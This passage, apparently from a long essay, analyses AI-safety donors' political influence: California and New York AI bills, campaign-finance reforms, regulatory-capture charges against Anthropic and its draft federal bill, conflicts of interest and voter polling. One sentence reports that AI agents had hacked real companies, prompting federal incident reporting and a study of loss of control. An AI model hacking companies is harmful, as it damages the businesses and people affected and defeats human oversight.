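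Like the Kochs, the AI-safety network's donors fund research, training and campaigns at once, and a few grantmakers choose where much of the money goes. Like the Democracy Alliance, the network supports scores of separate groups that sometimes disagree. It has no equivalent of Americans for Prosperity's volunteers in every district. If Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez are right about what made the Kochs effective, the network should be good at supplying experts but weak at making legislators fear their constituents.

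In *The Political Value of Cash*, law professor Abu El-Haj (2016) explains why proof is scarce. She found that lawyers who want tighter rules lack studies tracing how a donation leads to access, and how access then affects details such as a shelved amendment. She locates much of the influence in "access and personal ties, and the shared worldviews that result". If she is right, searching for bribes or instructions will miss much of it.

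### What the network wanted and what it got

Four disputes between 2024 and 2025 show what AI-safety groups could achieve before their super PACs existed or had spent much.

| Measure | What safety groups wanted | Result | Other forces at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety plans, a shutdown capability and liability for developers of the costliest models | Passed; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it | OpenAI, Meta, Google, investors and several Democrats in Congress opposed it |
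| SB 53, California, 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Newsom signed it | Newsom's own expert panel had recommended transparency; Anthropic endorsed it |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, with fines up to $30 million | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it without the ban and with much lower fines | Industry lobbying; California offered a milder model |
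| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Its defeat | The Senate removed it 99–1; another attempt failed in December | Governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups in both parties opposed it |

SB 1047 is the clearest test because the network's goal was most distinctive there. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded, co-sponsored the bill. It passed both houses easily, so the advocates could evidently persuade legislators. After lobbying by most of California's technology industry, Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people used them.

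The safety groups then got about half of what they wanted. SB 53 kept the earlier bill's transparency requirements but dropped its liability and shutdown provisions. Donors may have paid for the persistence that brought Scott Wiener back a year later with a bill Newsom could sign. Alternatively, industry opposition may have determined what the law contained, and the safety groups accepted what remained. The RAISE Act also went from a strong bill to a transparency law, which favours the second explanation.

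The 99–1 vote was the network's largest victory, but it deserves less credit for that vote than for its other victories. Republican senators had their own reasons to protect state laws, such as Tennessee's law protecting musicians from AI imitations, and Public First did not yet exist. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, a step towards what Congress had refused to do.

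Events have since changed policy more than the donors could. Hashim and Irwin report that a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, first met in October 2026. It ordered a study of AI risks, including loss of control, and asked Emil Michael, a Defense Department official and critic of effective altruism, to set up incident reporting. An administration that openly despised the movement adopted one of its main demands after AI agents had hacked real companies. Donors may have helped make incident reporting one of the government's options, but their money can hardly have bought Michael's cooperation.

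### Whether legislators are afraid

If a group's threat to spend against a politician works, the group spends nothing and leaves no record. Daniel Tokaji and Renata Strause interviewed members of Congress, candidates and staff for a 2014 study, and heard that threats of outside spending were real but mostly implied, since politicians knew what had happened to colleagues. That matches how Fairshake's victories influenced Congress, but the interviews can't show how many votes changed.

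New York offers a possible example. Leading the Future named Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025, and the next month Governor Hochul, who had her own re-election campaign ahead, insisted on weakening his bill. The timing is consistent with fear of the group's spending, but she may also have disliked being stricter than California or worried about Trump's order against state AI laws, issued the same month.

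In July 2026, a month after Bores lost, Lieu introduced his bill with a Republican co-sponsor, which is evidence against the idea that fear of Leading the Future kept legislators quiet. But Lieu holds a safe seat, and the members most likely to be afraid are those who sponsored nothing. Leading the Future's decline creates a chance to test the idea. If fear had kept legislators quiet, members in competitive districts should sponsor more AI bills in 2027 than they did in 2025. The test would be imperfect, because the public has also become more worried about AI, and threats from safety donors may also lead members to sponsor bills.

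### Making philanthropy answer to the public

Few proposals for reforming campaign finance would affect this money. Abu El-Haj thinks this is inevitable because the First Amendment protects "advocacy, lobbying, news media or basic research", so donors who reach a limit on one kind of spending switch to another.

Disclosure is the most modest remedy. The House of Representatives already requires nongovernmental witnesses to report federal grants and foreign government money related to their testimony. Congress could extend that rule to money from large private donors and require public staff records to list each fellow's funder. It could also make donor-advised funds name the people behind gifts to groups that lobby. Some donors may fear retaliation if they are named, but that objection is weak for a foundation that must already publish its grants, and limiting the rule to gifts above, say,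 $100,000 would exempt nearly everyone else.

Government could instead reduce its need for donated staff. Until 1995 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $20 million a year and gave members publicly funded advice. Horizon's 2023 grant from Good Ventures was more than half the office's annual budget. Reviving the office would give legislators another source of advice while leaving donors free to fund whomever they like. Opponents reply that a public office can be biased too, and Republicans closed the original partly because they thought it was.

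Others want the public to choose where the money goes. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let 50 residents, picked to reflect the population, decide how to distribute €25 million of her inheritance. They met over several weekends with expert advice and divided it among 77 organisations. A grantmaker could give a similar panel a tenth of its AI policy budget, or a veto over grants to groups that lobby. This would partly meet Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's request for democratic judgment. It would not meet the objection of the philosopher Alice Crary (2026), who argues that strategic giving works within an unjust distribution of wealth when it ought to challenge it, because the panel would only decide how a billionaire's money is spent.

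Abu El-Haj notes that many civic groups are now Washington offices that depend on foundation grants and have few active members. She proposes rebuilding parties and associations that people of all classes join, and raising turnout in primaries, where a few donors and activists have the most influence. AI-safety donors could act on this by funding groups whose members elect the leaders and set the policy. They would then have to accept that the members might care more about data centres and jobs than about extinction.

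The main objection to all the proposals that shift control is that the public tends to notice dangers late. When Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, a panel of citizens would probably have chosen to fund something else. The objection applies much less to a lobbying grant in 2026, when the danger is widely reported and the public can form its own view.

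## Whose interests the money serves

Most Americans now see some danger in AI, so donors who fund AI safety can say they are spending on the public's behalf. Many of them also own shares in companies they want the government to regulate. A sceptic can look for evidence of a donor's motives by asking whether the policy would make the donor richer, and whether the donor has done anything a person seeking only profit would avoid.

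### Pandemics or crypto

Protect Our Future said its purpose was to prevent pandemics, and it repeatedly denied serving Sam Bankman-Fried's business. He had a lot to gain from a friendly Congress. In 2022 he was campaigning for a Senate bill to put much of the crypto market under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which the industry generally preferred to the stricter Securities and Exchange Commission.

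After FTX collapsed, an effective altruist checked the 27 candidates backed by Protect Our Future for ties to crypto and counted 16 who had spoken well of it, had help from its lobby or held a committee seat of interest to the industry. Maxwell Frost of Florida received nearly $1 million in help, almost all of it after he announced a crypto advisory council for his campaign. Bankman-Fried was the only donor to a second committee, Opportunity for Tomorrow, which shared an address and a treasurer with Protect Our Future. Three of the four candidates it supported had made pro-crypto statements.

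Sixteen out of 27 is 59%, but the investigator did not check how many other Democrats would have met the same loose standard. One of the 16, Antonio Delgado, made the list because of a House subcommittee seat, although he was running for lieutenant governor of New York. When a reader looked into the committee seats, the investigator agreed to issue a correction.

Protect Our Future's overlap with Web3 Forward, a crypto super PAC, is a better clue. Web3 Forward backed 14 candidates, eight of whom Protect Our Future also backed. How suspicious that is depends on how many candidates the two committees were choosing from. If there were 100, independent choices would produce about four shared names on average, and eight or more only about 1% of the time. If there were 60, the average would be about six, and eight or more would turn up nearly a quarter of the time. Both committees also favored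 probable winners in safe seats, which would lead them to some of the same candidates even if their aims differed.

Protect Our Future's spending suggests that its donor cared about more than crypto. About two-thirds of the $21.3 million it had spent by late July 2022 went on the races of Carrick Flynn, Lucy McBath and Valerie Foushee, and the investigator found no crypto ties for any of them. Over $11 million went on the race of Flynn, a newcomer who avoided the subject of crypto.

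The pandemic aim was therefore probably real, but the committee could also have served Bankman-Fried's business. One reader of the investigation argued that every winner knew who had written the cheques and would decide whether to write more, so the spending advanced his interests even if his motive was pure. Bankman-Fried weakened his own case in November 2022, when he told the journalist Kelsey Piper that his public support for regulation had been "just PR".

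### Would regulation make Anthropic richer?

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to control an industry come to serve it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Safety rules could do this because much of their cost is the same for large and small companies. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a startup with $100 million would spend a tenth of its money on them in the first year. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it would spend less than 0.01% of its money. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

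The laws that Anthropic has supported do not fit this account well. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals, not on startups. OpenAI and Meta are also incumbents and should profit if such rules kept out new competitors, but OpenAI's president and Meta have paid to fight state AI rules. This suggests that people who know the business expect the rules to cost them money.

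A narrower version of the argument is still plausible. SB 53 makes companies publish safety plans, and Anthropic was already publishing its own, so the law required little new of it and made others catch up. The company's support has also grown as bills became milder. In July 2024 it asked California to weaken SB 1047. After the bill was amended, Dario Amodei told Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and the next year Anthropic endorsed SB 53. This is consistent with a company protecting its profits, or with one that thought the stricter bill was badly written.

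In its S-1, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that the regulation it advocates "could increase our compliance burdens" and slow its growth (Lansing 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). It added that regulators had used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny. Such warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic expects regulation to hurt it, because shareholders can sue over an omitted risk and lawyers list nearly everything. But if Anthropic expected regulation to shut out its competitors, it had a reason to hint at this to investors, from whom it was raising more than $80 billion.

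The strongest evidence of self-interest is a bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated privately in Congress, which *Politico* published on 16 October 2026. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July:

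- Both bills require outside evaluators to assess AI companies, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit.
- To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no weight to the department's judgment. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of letting the model out.
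- Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim acknowledges the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but was not sure it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override state laws. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it.

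Sacks alleged a different kind of self-interest. A company trying to shut out startups would want rules that only a rich firm could meet. Anthropic's draft asked for fairly weak rules and strong protection against officials, which makes sense for a company that the Trump administration had already punished. Critics who cite both the draft and Sacks's theory need to explain why a company that would profit from strict rules proposed lax ones.

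The reaction also shows that Anthropic does not control the donor network. Hashim's publication is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, whose backers include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Steven Adler, who gave to a Public First super PAC, told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". If the network existed to make Anthropic richer, it would not include critics like these.

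Unlike these critics, however, future ones might depend mainly on Anthropic's money. As the company's staff and founders give away their shares, they could become the main funders of the groups that test AI companies and recommend rules for them. Luke Kemp's worry that funders select for ideas they like would then apply to Anthropic's own overseers, and a group that wanted the company shut down would struggle to raise money. One effective altruist has proposed checking in five years whether Anthropic wealth supplies more than 40% of the field's funding, and whether groups that recommended binding limits on AI companies grew more slowly than the rest.

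### What shares mean for employees who give

An ordinary employee has very little financial motive to donate. Suppose an engineer with $10 million in Anthropic shares gave Alex Bores $7,000 on the day he announced his campaign. Eric Neyman estimated that $85,000 in donations raised Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point, so the engineer's gift would have raised it by about 0.08 points. If electing Bores raised Anthropic's value by 1%, which is far more than one member of a House of 435 is likely to do, the engineer's shares would gain $100,000. The expected return on the $7,000 would therefore be about $80.

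The calculation is different for the founders. If the seven co-founders have equal stakes, their pledge implies that each stake was worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Amodei's $1 million gift to a super PAC would pay for itself if it raised the value of his stake by 0.005%. No outsider could detect such a small effect, because Anthropic's value has moved by hundreds of billions of dollars since the offering. A large political gift can therefore be a good investment for a founder, but only if the policy it supports raises the company's value, which is disputed.

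The founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity reduces the motive of personal gain, but they still have an interest in the share price. Someone who plans to spend billions of dollars on mosquito nets or AI safety can fund more of either if the shares rise. This interest may be harder to guard against than greed, because a donor can sincerely believe that whatever helps the company helps the world. Anyone has been able to buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market since November, and the company now faces shareholder pressure for profits, as Huamani (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

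Some OpenAI employees gave money to the side opposing their company's president, Greg Brockman. Mission Local found that two of them gave a combined $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance and another gave $200,000 to Dream NYC. It is hard to see how these donations would help their careers or the value of their shares. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, pointed out that people with such rare skills can risk disagreeing with their bosses.

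### Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz has the most awkward conflict of interest, because he is the largest funder of AI-safety nonprofits and was an early investor in Anthropic, where he was a nonvoting board observer. His stake would be worth billions of dollars today, according to a *New York Times* report that Matrice Jacobine (2026) excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have since moved the stake into a nonprofit that they decline to name.

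Moskovitz told the *Times* that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down". He said this as Anthropic went public, when an investor seeking profit would have kept quiet. Both the statement and his giving up the personal gain count in his favour.

The secrecy counts against him because outsiders cannot check whether the unnamed nonprofit still holds the shares or which groups it funds. If it does still hold them, it has more to give away when Anthropic does well, and its grants might go to groups that evaluate Anthropic or lobby for rules that affect it. He could largely settle the matter by naming the nonprofit and publishing a timetable for selling the shares.

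### Leading the Future's backers

Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors' financial interest is simpler than Anthropic's because it doesn't depend on a theory about incumbents. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI startups and in OpenAI, and Brockman helps run OpenAI. Fewer rules would save these companies money and let them release products sooner, so the donors might profit.

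Donors who oppose slowing AI down may still believe in their cause. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths from disease and accidents that the technology could prevent. If a longtermist's stated beliefs count as evidence of sincerity, so do his. But it is hard to find a donor on this side who has acted against his financial interests as Moskovitz did when he publicly called for a company he had invested in to slow down. Brockman did face criticism from his staff, but he withdrew his planned second gift partly because of it.

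Brockman and his wife also gave about $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. He may like Trump, but a company that sells to the government and wants to stop regulations its rivals favour has obvious reasons to want the president's goodwill. MAGA Inc. also doesn't promote a particular view of AI that its donors could be supporting.

The companies in the two camps want similar things on state laws, since Anthropic's draft would also have replaced state rules on frontier AI with national ones. But Anthropic also asked for new federal duties on itself, however weak. Profit therefore explains its conduct less fully than it explains Leading the Future's, though this does not show that either side is right about AI.

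### What voters say they want

Voters agree with the safety donors on the broad question of regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. The *Politico* poll that found 63% worried about human extinction came out in September 2026, while the administration was attacking effective altruism for spreading that fear. On this evidence, Leading the Future's donors are further from public opinion than the safety donors are.

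In other polls, people also express worries that are not the donors' main concern. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Most people also oppose data centres near their homes, and the ballot measures of 3 November 2026 let voters act on that opposition.

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres, including five complete bans and 12 partial ones, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

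The result is less national than it sounds because 21 of the 41 contests were in Ohio, and four of those concerned pieces of land in the same town, Wilmington. Nine of the 41 were non-binding. Still, the contests took place in ten states, and voters had also favoured limits in all six earlier votes that year.

None of these measures addressed the risk of AI escaping human control. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that voters were concerned about electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting such projects for years. A ban in one Ohio town may move a data centre to the next county without making any AI model safer.

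Some donors recognise the gap between their priorities and those of voters. Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind over its Pentagon contract and gave to Scott Wiener's campaign, told Mission Local that people are reasonably preoccupied with "putting food on the table and making car payments".

### Sharing a fear and sharing a programme

A voter who thinks AI is dangerous could still reject a donor's proposals for dealing with it. To support them, she would also have to think that government can reduce the danger, prefer the donor's rules to the alternatives, and care enough about the issue to vote on it. Suppose four in five of the worried 63% met the first condition, and four in five of those remaining met each of the next two. Only 32% of the public would then support the donor's proposals. The four-in-five figure is invented, but the example shows how most people could worry about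 AI while only a minority supports a particular policy on it.

People who share the fear disagree about the remedy. On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI. Nolan reports that they included Jacob Coxon, who had quit the company over safety. Yet Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that building such systems is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company will not slow down unless its rivals do too. Amodei and the protesters could both cite the 63% in the *Politico* poll, so it can't be a mandate for either.

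Better polling would help show what voters want. A survey could describe the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and a ban on automated AI research, give the main objection to each, and ask people which they prefer and what they would give up for it. Donors who say they speak for the public could easily afford this, and they should publish the results even if voters disagree with them.

If the survey showed that voters fully agreed with the donors, critics could no longer say that the donors were imposing their views, but the equality argument would still apply. Suppose 80% of voters want AI rules, 80% want cheaper medicines, and Congress has time for one bill. A donor who spends $20 million on candidates who care about AI helps decide which comes first. Both majorities might eventually get what they want, but a voter who needs the medicines could not change the order by giving $50.

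Popular support makes the inequality less harmful, since a donor who helps pass what most people want does less damage than one who blocks it. But it justifies the donations only while most voters agree with the donors. If most voters came to think the danger from AI was exaggerated, a donor who relied on that justification would have to stop giving. Few longtermists would stop, because they believe the danger is real whatever the polls show, and Leading the Future's donors did not wait for majority support before they started giving.
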